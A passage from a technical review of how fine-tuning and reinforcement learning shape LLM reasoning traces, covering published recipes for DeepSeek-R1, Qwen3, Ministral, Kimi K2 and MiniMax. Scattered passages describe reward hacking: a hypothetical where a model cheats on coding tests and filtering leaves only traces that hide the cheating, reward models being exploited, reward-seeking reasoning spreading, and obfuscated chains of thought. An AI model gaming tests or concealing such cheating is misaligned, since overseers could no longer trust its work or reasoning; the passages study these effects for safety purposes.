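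In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) compared the two options on 1,000 examples of multi-step tasks with software tools. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3.5, which could already reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of 200 test tasks in which the model produced a final answer.

| | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
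|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, with thinking on | 41.0 | 53.5 |
| Loss on traces, tool calls and answers | 35.0 | 17.5 |
| Loss on tool calls and answers only | 59.5 | 86.0 |

Training on the traces made both models worse at finishing tasks. Finishing a task did not mean solving it, though, since even the masked models matched fewer than 10% of the numbers in the reference answers. The larger model trained on traces also made 6.7 tool calls per task, compared with 4.0 for its masked counterpart, so it may have finished less often because it used up its eight turns.

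Ouajdi and colleagues also generated their traces in an unusual order, running the tool calls first and then having language models write a question and a rationale to fit them. The unmasked models therefore learned to imitate rationales written after the outcome was known. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains models to decide when to intervene, avoids this problem by using only traces that the model wrote before supervision and that led to the right decision. It also masks those traces.

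Masking can also apply to part of a response. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), some training examples contain a wrong first answer, a critique and a revision. The wrong answer has a loss weight of 0 and the rest has a weight of 1, so the model learns to correct the wrong answer but isn't trained to produce it.

### Where the traces come from

People and simple programs produced the first traces, as in the scratchpad experiments of Nye and colleagues. Human traces are expensive, and a model's own successful attempts are cheaper. Zelikman and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with STaR ("self-taught reasoner"). The model attempts a set of problems with written reasoning, a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, and fine-tuning on those produces a model that can solve more problems in the next round.

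A model can't learn this way from problems it always fails. For those problems, STaR gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. This extended training to harder problems, but the resulting traces justify an answer the model had been given. *Why2Speak* excludes this kind of text.

Developers now call the filtering step rejection sampling. A model writes several responses to each prompt, and only those that pass a check become training data. As in RL, if the check covers only the final answer, responses with faulty reasoning pass when they happen to reach the right answer.

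The third source of traces is a stronger model. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples made for R1. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 70.0 on the 2024 AIME for the largest of them, which was built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 79.8 for R1. Imitation can therefore produce a strong reasoning model if another model has already produced the traces.

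### Three recipes and their filters

The published recipes for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 all include SFT on long traces before RL, but they filter the data differently.

| SFT stage | What the developer removes |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, cold start | Wrong answers, repetition, mixed languages, unreadable formats |
| DeepSeek-R1, second round | Wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs, code blocks in the reasoning |
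| Qwen3, cold start: questions | Questions that are hard to verify, and those a model can answer without reasoning |
| Qwen3, cold start: responses | Wrong answers, heavy repetition, guesswork, conflict between reasoning and summary, shifts of language or style, near-copies of validation questions |
| Ministral 3, reasoning SFT | Poor formatting, excessive repetition, unwanted changes of language |

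**DeepSeek-R1.** DeepSeek built its cold-start data from the output of R1-Zero, which had skipped SFT. R1-Zero wrote several attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators then rewrote some traces in a more conversational style. A language model rewrote more traces using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated reasoning into the language of the question and wrote a clean solution from each trace, with instructions to add no new steps.

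R1-Zero usually writes "we" or avoids pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose "I" because users find it more engaging, and acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should. DeepSeek attributes the vivid style of R1's reasoning mainly to its own engineering. R1's use of "I" therefore partly reflects DeepSeek's choice of style and is weak evidence about how the model works.

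The reported sizes of this data set differ. DeepSeek reports "thousands" of examples, while the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more than 100,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, notes that the data set's exact composition is unknown.

After the first round of RL, DeepSeek used the resulting model for rejection sampling and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples. For questions whose answers simple rules couldn't check, DeepSeek-V3 compared the responses with a reference answer. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought for some of these, but not for simple messages such as "hello". DeepSeek wanted this reasoning to have short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and to begin with what the user needs, including unstated needs. The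 whole set contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

According to DeepSeek's training settings, both rounds of SFT started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the second round didn't continue from the model that had just gone through RL. The final R1 could benefit from that RL only through the examples that the RL-trained model wrote.

For **Qwen3**, Alibaba first removed questions that had several parts or no checkable answer. It then removed those that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer correctly without a chain of thought, so that the remaining problems would require reasoning. DeepSeek, by contrast, added simple sums with traces of two or three sentences, to keep such outputs concise. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote several responses to each of Alibaba's remaining questions. For questions it consistently failed to answer correctly, human annotators assessed the accuracy of its responses.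 Alibaba trained on a small selection of the filtered responses for as few steps as possible, because it wanted to teach basic patterns of reasoning and leave room for RL to improve them.

After RL on reasoning problems, Alibaba ran another round of SFT, which it calls thinking-mode fusion, to teach one model both to reason before answering and to answer directly. To make the thinking examples, Alibaba had the RL-trained model answer the cold-start questions again and kept the good responses. The direct examples cover a wide range of tasks and contain an empty thinking block before the answer. A flag in the prompt sets the mode, but some thinking examples have no flag, so the model learns to think by default. In long conversations with several flags, the model learns to follow the last one.

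The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7 on the 2024 AIME with thinking and 40.1 without. Alibaba also found that when it stopped the reasoning partway and inserted a sentence saying that time was short, the model gave an answer based on its unfinished reasoning, although Alibaba had never trained it to do so.

Alibaba trained six smaller Qwen3 models without most of this process. It first trained them to imitate the responses of larger Qwen3 models in both modes. The smaller models then generated their own responses, and training moved their next-token probabilities towards those of a larger model. Alibaba reports that this took a tenth of the computing time and gave better results than the full process.

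*Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes a simpler recipe for models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. To make the reasoning versions, Mistral fine-tunes the pretrained models on a mixture of short and long chains of thought. The long ones come with a system prompt with an instruction to reason, and they cover conversation, tool use and images as well as mathematics and code. The filters listed for this stage check only the form of the traces, not whether the answers are right.

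Ordinary SFT worked badly for the smallest model, which became verbose, repeated itself and sometimes never stopped. Mistral instead trained the model to match the probabilities that a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, gave to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than a single correct token because they also show which alternatives were nearly as good. This reduced the verbosity and made the later RL more stable.

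### How filters shape reasoning without RL

Filtering changes how much of each kind of reasoning the training data contains, and the model learns the resulting proportions. Filtering by rejection sampling is close to RL, because keeping an attempt is like giving it a reward of 1 and discarding it is like giving it a reward of 0. However, the attempts come from a fixed model, while in RL the model that generates them changes as it learns.

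Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks and cheats on 10 of them by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Its reasoning discloses the cheating in eight of those ten cases. A developer who wants well-behaved traces removes those eight. Two of the remaining 92 traces contain cheating, so the cheating rate falls from 10% to about 2%, but the share of cheating disclosed in the reasoning falls from 80% to zero. A model trained on the remaining traces may cheat less, but its only training examples of cheating are ones where the reasoning doesn't disclose it.

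None of the three recipes describes a filter for admissions of misconduct, but two of the Qwen3 filters could have a similar effect. Removing traces that "clearly indicate guesswork" could teach a model to stop guessing, or to guess without saying so. Removing traces that conflict with their summaries makes the written reasoning agree with the answer, but doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the answer. Alibaba didn't test for either effect, so both remain possibilities. A developer could still shape the chain of thought heavily through its choice of SFT data, even if it never applied RL rewards to the chain of thought.

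### Training with reasoning and then removing it

Reasoning can improve training data without appearing in it. A model works through a problem step by step, then the developer deletes the steps and trains the same model or another one to give the answer directly. In 2024, Yu and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, using several methods that generate extra tokens before answering. The direct-answer models kept much of the benefit on some tasks, but the approach failed on mathematics problems that needed a chain of thought.

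Removing the steps gradually can work better than removing them all at once. In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber first trained models on full working, then deleted a few more tokens from its beginning at each stage until only the answer was left. For 37 × 24, the line with 740 would go first, and the model would have to carry that result internally while writing the next line. GPT-2, a small model, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Nye and colleagues had found no significant benefit from earlier scratchpad training when they switched addition models straight to direct answers. The gradual schedule could plausibly explain the different results, though the tasks and models also differ.

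Developers also drop reasoning for practical reasons. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model with the same base and SFT data mix. The developers train the thinking version on the traces and leave out conversations that lack them. For the direct version, they discard any reasoning in the source data and train on the answers alone.

Fine-tuning can accidentally remove a model's visible reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning traces. In two of them, Qwen3-8B and a Nemotron model, the share of chemistry responses with a complete, non-empty trace fell to zero. Accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%, so checking only the answers would have missed the loss.

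The formatting of training examples that lacked reasoning traces greatly affected how much the models still reasoned after fine-tuning. Such examples can omit the thinking block or include an empty one before each answer, which trains the model to close the block as soon as it opens. A Llama model distilled from R1 still produced valid traces in 71% of chemistry responses after training with empty blocks, but in none after training without blocks. For Qwen3-8B, however, omitting the block preserved more reasoning outside chemistry.

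Twist and colleagues then masked the empty block, so the model was no longer trained to leave it empty. This preserved much more reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron. But the Llama model kept traces in 62% of chemistry responses, fewer than with unmasked empty blocks, and Olmo 3 still produced traces that broke off.

On school mathematics, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B wrote valid reasoning traces for 60% of problems. It answered 80% of all problems correctly, and 98% of those with valid traces. The model seems to have kept its ability to reason but used it less often, although the problems on which it still reasoned may also have been easier. In either case, the absence of visible reasoning is poor evidence that a model was never trained on reasoning traces.

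### Gemini with and without the later stages

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested which stage of training produces a model's safety-relevant behaviour. The team applied only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as RL.

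The comparison covered four kinds of test:

- ethical and alignment dilemmas, with an automated rater judging whether the model chose wrongly and whether it noticed that it was being tested;
- harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful;
- a programming task in which the model could cheat to improve its measured speed;
- 50,000 anonymised user prompts, with automated raters looking for unwanted behaviour in both the reasoning and the responses.

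The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across these tests, which the team had not expected. The team attributes most of the safety-relevant properties it measured to the combination of pretraining and SFT, but warns against extending the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini. It also notes that many of the raters' detections in the user prompts are probably false alarms.

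The experiment shows that pretraining and SFT are enough to produce the behaviour. The team didn't vary the SFT data, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects, and the paper's title is somewhat stronger than the design supports. Other work by the team does support the view that SFT has a strong influence. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits and then on conversations that displayed them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples.

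A more serious objection is that the SFT data may itself come from models trained with RL. The post doesn't describe Gemini's SFT mixture, which could combine human-written examples, filtered responses from earlier Gemini models and traces from models that had already gone through RL. A model trained only on the data from DeepSeek's second round of SFT, for example, would inherit habits from RL without going through RL itself. If Gemini's mixture included such data, the Gemini result would show that a behaviour entered the model during SFT, but the behaviour would have originated in an earlier model's RL.

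Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, makes this more plausible. It describes some of Gemini's unusual traits, including negative emotion and confusion about dates, as "hereditary". Removing "rollouts" (recorded model attempts) that displayed an unwanted trait from the SFT data often did surprisingly little to remove the trait from the trained model. To separate the influence of SFT from that of earlier RL, the team would need to repeat the comparison with SFT data that no RL-trained model had written.

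## What does reinforcement learning do to reasoning tokens?

Reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that came before high-scoring answers more likely, including steps that did nothing to produce those answers. In the simplest setup, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the training signal doesn't show which steps helped. Developers can also shape the reasoning directly, through rules about its format, language or length, or through a reward model that takes it as input.

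### How a reward for the answer reaches the reasoning

In each training step for R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes four attempts at 37 × 24 and only the first ends in 888, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A quarter of the attempts are correct, as in the earlier example with sixteen, so the advantages are again about +1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. In simplified form, training then tries to increase

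Σ Aᵢ log P(token | question and earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every token of every attempt. This is like SFT on the model's own attempts, with each attempt weighted by its advantage. A positive weight makes the model imitate the attempt, and a negative weight pushes it away.

Suppose the correct attempt reads "37 × 20 = 740. Note that 37 is prime. 37 × 4 = 148. The sum is 888." The remark about primes doesn't affect the answer, but its tokens get the same +1.73 as the line with 740. If a wrong attempt also found 740 and 148 but added them incorrectly, the tokens in those two correct steps get −0.58.

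Other attempts partly correct such errors. If all four attempts contain the remark about primes, the pushes cancel, because 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 is about zero. If only the correct attempt and one wrong attempt contain it, the net push is 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15. These sums ignore differences in context and length. Over many attempts, a step therefore becomes more likely if it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Often it does so because it helps, but GRPO reinforces it just the same if it merely appears alongside something that helps.

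If every attempt at a question earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore look for questions of moderate difficulty. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes keeping only mathematics problems that a strong model solved in one to eight of ten attempts. Rare successes get the most weight. When only one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87.

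Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). For each attempt, training tries to bring this quantity to zero:

r − r̄ − τ log(P_new / P_old).

Here r̄ is the mean reward, P is the probability of the whole attempt before and after the update, and τ is a constant that limits the change. With τ set to 1, the correct attempt at 37 × 24 should become about 2.1 times as likely, and each wrong one about 0.78 times as likely. If the correct attempt is 1,000 tokens long, its probability doubles when the probability of each token rises by an average of less than 0.1%. Each update therefore changes the reasoning only slightly, and the effects build up over thousands of steps.

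Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer although no reward favored length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. A length limit affects reasoning even without an explicit penalty, because a response cut off before its answer can't earn the reward for a correct one.

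### Why "wait" can depend on a training setting

*DeepSeek-R1* also describes a sudden increase in R1-Zero's use of "wait" when reconsidering its work, and calls this an "aha moment". MiniMax found that how often such words appear depends partly on a technical detail of RL.

To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability. This limit mostly holds back rare tokens. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the update stops pushing it up. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the limit, because even a rise to 100% would be an increase of only 11%.

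MiniMax's base model rarely wrote "However", "Recheck", "Wait" or "Aha", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning. MiniMax used each batch of attempts for 16 rounds of updates. After the first round, these words tended to exceed GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can change, which excluded them from later updates. Long reasoning failed to develop properly, and MiniMax replaced GRPO with CISPO, which limits the weight of such tokens but keeps them in the update. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, CISPO matched a competing method's mathematics score in half as many steps. The comparison shows that the limit matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reflective words.

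DeepSeek set a much looser limit in R1's first RL stage, and warns that a strict limit can remove many tokens from the update. The number of times a model writes "wait" is therefore weak evidence of how often it reconsiders.

### Vestigial reasoning

Some reasoning steps may survive only because they once accompanied success. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares them to organs that have lost their function. Writing a step may help the model reach the right answer early in training, but the model may later learn to do the same work internally. The written step then neither raises nor lowers the reward, so training does not push the model to drop it.

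The post draws on an experiment in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded it for following a simple rule that it had to discover, such as approving Canadian applicants. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. When Arditi forced it to start with its recommendation, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time. Changing the prompt to ask only for a recommendation raised this to 81.3%.

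The post concludes that the model could do most of the task without writing its reasoning, and attributes the remaining loss to the unfamiliar format. That slightly overstates the model's performance. If half the applications called for approval, guessing would score 50%, and the model would have kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The improvement from changing the prompt suggests that format explains part of the loss. The rest could also come from format, or from the model's reliance on what it writes.

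Another result from the loan experiments fits the explanation better. Arditi and colleagues tried rules based on other attributes, such as income, and counted how often the model mentioned the relevant one. Mentions tended to increase during RL if using the attribute had correlated with correct decisions before training, and to decrease if it had correlated with wrong ones. So what the model wrote depended on which kinds of reasoning happened to accompany reward at the start.

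A length penalty might remove much vestigial reasoning, because useless tokens would then reduce the reward. The post's author and one commenter expect this, but the loan experiment didn't test it. None of the rewards DeepSeek describes for R1 penalizes length, which may help explain why the model reasons at such length even on easy questions.

### Which parts of an attempt improve

Even when RL raises a model's score a lot, the reasoning may account for little of the gain. Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, tested this on search agents, which are models that look up documents to answer questions. The study divides an agent's work into four roles:

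- writing the intermediate reasoning;
- deciding whether to search again or answer;
- writing search queries;
- extracting the final answer.

In each attempt, either the model from before RL or the RL-trained model handled each role. Selvendran ran all 16 combinations and used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the total gain among the roles. A role's Shapley value is the average gain from switching that role to the trained model, taken over every order in which the roles could be switched.

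In a made-up example with two roles, trained reasoning alone adds 5 points, trained decisions alone add 3, and the two together add 20. Reasoning adds 5 points if it is switched to the trained version first and 17 if it is switched second, so its share is the average, 11 points, and decisions get the other 9. Of the 20 points, 12 appear only when both roles are trained.

RL raised the agents' accuracy by up to 32 points, and query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In smaller base models, much of the gain came from the combination of reasoning and decisions. In larger models, and in those that already produced well-formatted answers, less of the gain came from reasoning and more from answer extraction.

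The tests marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the expected text, so part of the gain from extraction may come from learning to give a short answer in the accepted form. The agents were also small by current standards and answered factual questions, so the proportions could be quite different for mathematics. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat a higher score after RL as proof of better reasoning.

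### Why a trait becomes more common

The same logic applies to any trait that appears in some attempts and not in others, such as checking the result, using a certain phrase or taking a shortcut. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to identify and measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team checked the framework on several RL pipelines.

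A toy calculation, much simpler than that framework, shows the basic effect. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a question include a check of the result. Attempts with a check succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. Of every 100 attempts, 12 succeed with a check and 32 without one. If the model learns to copy the successful attempts in those proportions, 27% of its next attempts will include a check, and 36% will after another round.

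The calculation gives the same result whether the check causes the extra successes or just tends to occur in attempts that use a better method. The result does depend on how common checks are at the start. If only 1% of attempts include one, a round of RL raises the share to just 1.5%, and if none do, RL has no checks to reinforce. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the model's state before RL shapes what RL reinforces. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL can also match different problems to different strategies found in the pretraining data, which is relevant to where the reasoning ability comes from.

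For the same total amount of training, a greater variety of tasks also favors general habits. If a model trains equally on ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gains from a tenth of the attempts, while a habit that helps with all ten gains from every attempt.

Seeking reward could be one such general habit. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about how to obtain reward with behavior that scores well without considering reward. In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out rarer and still become dominant if enough variety is added to the tasks. This shows how such reasoning could spread without any developer rewarding it directly, although a toy model can't show how much variety a real model would need.

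### Four kinds of pressure

Developers can apply four kinds of pressure to reasoning during RL:

- a reward for the final answer alone;
- rules about the format, language or length of the reasoning;
- a reward model that sees the reasoning;
- a separate reward for each step, known as process supervision.

Rewarding only the answer leaves the model the most freedom in how it reasons. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, apart from a formatting rule on tags, because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found, with a small model on toy tasks, that scoring only the output can still change the reasoning before it.

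**Rules** score features that a program can check. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, subtracts 0.6 from the reward when the reasoning trace in the final response is empty. Its developers added the rule because a model could otherwise skip reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety requirements. The rule pushes the model to write something, but only the other parts of the reward affect what it writes.

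Small bonuses can have a large influence under GRPO. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded the share of words in the target language. Suppose the target is English and four attempts are all correct and properly formatted, but one is entirely in English and the other three are 90% English. Their total rewards differ by only 0.1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also small, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. On that question, the choice of language is reinforced as strongly as correctness was in the multiplication example. Moonshot's rule doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the differences from the mean would be just +0.075 and −0.025.

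Penalizing long reasoning can encourage giving up. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that manages a model's reasoning and can end it. Suppose the only penalty is for going over budget, and more reasoning has a 20% chance of producing the right answer, worth 1 point, but is certain to incur a penalty of 0.3. Continuing would score −0.1 on average and stopping would score 0, so the controller would do better by giving up. The researchers therefore also penalize wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

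A reward model that is given the reasoning can reward almost any feature of it, including ones its developers never intended to reward. DeepSeek avoided such reward models for mathematics, code and logic because it had found that the models being trained learned to exploit them during large-scale RL. Developers can also expose the reasoning to a reward by accident, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each disclosed doing.

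**Process supervision**, which gives feedback on individual reasoning steps, was prominent before the current reasoning models. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with rewarding only the final answer on school mathematics. Both approaches produced similar numbers of correct answers, but the reasoning behind those answers was reliably sound only with feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, and used it to choose the best of many solutions rather than to run RL.

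Step rewards would catch the two errors, 730 and 158, that cancel to give 888, because a good grader would mark both lines wrong. But someone has to define a step and judge it, and a learned judge makes mistakes that the model can exploit. DeepSeek objected to using reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they score steps or outcomes. Checking only the final answer takes much less work and is harder to exploit, which helps explain why the training recipes for R1 and similar models are based on it.

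### What DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot report

The published recipes combine these pressures, and some of them leave out the detail that matters most for interpreting the reasoning.

| RL training | Rules beyond a correct answer | Reward model that sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Tags around the reasoning | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | Language consistency | None described |
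| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | Format and language consistency | Safety model: yes. Helpfulness model: no |
| MiniMax-M1 | Format and length | Probably, but not stated outright |
| Kimi K2 | A token budget for each type of task | Not stated |

**DeepSeek-R1.** The cold start made R1's reasoning more readable but weakened it, and the first RL stage recovered most of the loss. R1-Zero scored 77.9 on the 2024 AIME, while R1 scored 59.0 after the cold start and 74.0 after the first RL stage. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly reduced performance, but kept the reward because people prefer reasoning in a single language.

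The second RL stage came after another round of SFT and lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on those rewards could lead the model to exploit them. It trained the safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Each general question belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, so the safety model scored the reasoning for only some questions.

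This stage changed the model's conversational answers far more than its mathematics. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. These tests score only the answers, so they don't show how the safety reward affected the reasoning. The effect may have been small, since the reward applied to a short part of training, but that part came at the end, so no later stage could undo the effect before release.

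**MiniMax-M1.** MiniMax began RL with tasks whose answers rules could check, including about 50,000 mathematics problems, 53,000 logic problems and 30,000 programming problems. It then gradually added 25,000 general tasks scored by reward models. For questions with a known answer that could be worded in several ways, a reward model rated the match on a five-grade scale. For open-ended requests, it scored each response as worse than (−1), similar to (0) or better than (1) a reference response.

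These reward models favored longer responses regardless of the quality of the reasoning. MiniMax tried to fix this before RL with more varied training data and deliberately difficult examples, but the bias often returned once RL began. MiniMax then monitored response length during RL and recalibrated the reward models whenever the model being trained started writing more without doing better on its tasks.

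*MiniMax-M1* discusses this under the heading of bias towards long chains of thought and refers to "assessing such CoT responses". That strongly suggests that the reward models read the reasoning, but the report doesn't say so explicitly, and a bias towards long final answers could also have lengthened the output. If the reward models did read the reasoning, some of its length and style may have developed because they gave it higher scores.

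When training Kimi K2 with RL, Moonshot sets a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, and cuts off and penalizes responses that exceed it. It did this because RL tends to lengthen responses, and outside difficult reasoning tasks the extra tokens often don't help enough to be worth generating. Moonshot reports that the limit makes the model considerably more concise. A short trace from Kimi K2 therefore partly reflects this limit, and doesn't show that the model needed little computation to reach the answer.

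For tasks without an automatic check, such as creative writing, a version of the model serves as a critic that compares pairs of responses against written criteria. Moonshot keeps updating the critic with results from tasks that do have a check, to keep its judgments tied to objective outcomes. *Kimi K2* doesn't say whether the critic sees everything the model writes before its answer. Moonshot tested Kimi K2 as a model without a separate thinking mode, so any reasoning steps it writes would normally be part of the response. If the critic reads the whole response, it also grades those steps.

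Moonshot also uses a "faithfulness" judge as a reward model to find factual claims that the context doesn't support. Moonshot mentions the model's own reasoning chains as one setting where this matters. Faithfulness here means agreement with the available evidence. A chain of thought could meet that standard in every sentence and still not reflect how the model reached its answer.

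## Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or bring out what pretraining taught?

RL can create new reasoning, but in the open models researchers have tested most, it mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Some researchers think RL only raises the odds of solutions the base model would occasionally find anyway. Others think it can also combine skills from pretraining into solutions the base model would almost never write. Experiments with fully known pretraining data suggest that the outcome depends on what pretraining covered and how hard the RL problems are.

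### One attempt or many

A higher score on single attempts fits both views. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. This is its pass@64 on that problem. For a success rate of p, the general formula is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. If RL raises the success rate from 2% to 40%, single attempts succeed twenty times as often. But the base model could already reach the answer, so the gain may only reflect better selection among solutions it already had.

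Pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises. Suppose the base model has a 2% success rate on each of ten problems, and RL raises five of them to 40% but lowers the other five to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 20%, while average pass@64 falls from 73% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics straight after pretraining. The RL versions did better on single attempts, but the base models did better on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL version. In one of the team's own RL runs, the share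 of training questions solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

With so many attempts, a base model might get some answers right through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises this objection and argues that RL does favor correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked for faulty reasoning by reading solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models solved. The base model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the RL model for 23. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. So lucky guesses probably explain little of the result, although the team could check only a handful of problems from AIME, a much harder benchmark.

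In the same study, the base model also gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, which is what we would expect if RL had only made solutions the base model already had more likely. That test used just two problems, so it is weak evidence. A comparison with distillation is more informative. A Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's traces had a pass@k curve well above its base model's, so imitating a stronger model seems to have added solutions that RL had not.

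*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the model's internal activity. It reports that RL improved behavior by changing output probabilities, without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors.

### The dispute over the "aha moment"

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's habit of reconsidering its work as emerging during RL. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 questions from MATH. Before any RL, it wrote "Aha" and "wait", and in one response it wrote that it was overthinking and would try again. Nearly all the other base models they tested did similar things. DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned this behavior from the OpenAI answers in its pretraining data, though nobody has traced it to them.

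R1-Zero's responses contained self-reflection more often than its base model's did, so RL amplified this behavior. But Liu and colleagues found that responses with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also questioned whether R1-Zero's growing responses show that it was learning to reason more deeply. The full GRPO formula divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 when the attempt is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer.

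The habits a model has before RL can determine how much RL helps. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues studied four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. With the same RL training on a number puzzle, a small Qwen model improved far more than a Llama model of similar size. Before RL, the Qwen model checked and backtracked more than the Llama model did. After the researchers trained the Llama model on examples of these habits, RL improved it about as much as it had improved the Qwen model. Examples with wrong answers also worked, which suggests the habits mattered more than correct solutions.

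Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 models trained with RL from a base model that practically never wrote it. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote "wait". One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though the starting score was low partly because the prompt format suited the base model badly. That model used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens. But 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces started using the word.

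Olmo 3's intermediate versions show when the word can arrive.

| Olmo 3 7B, after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 4.03 |
| Training on long documents (base model) | 4.94 |
| RL straight from the base model | 12.68 |

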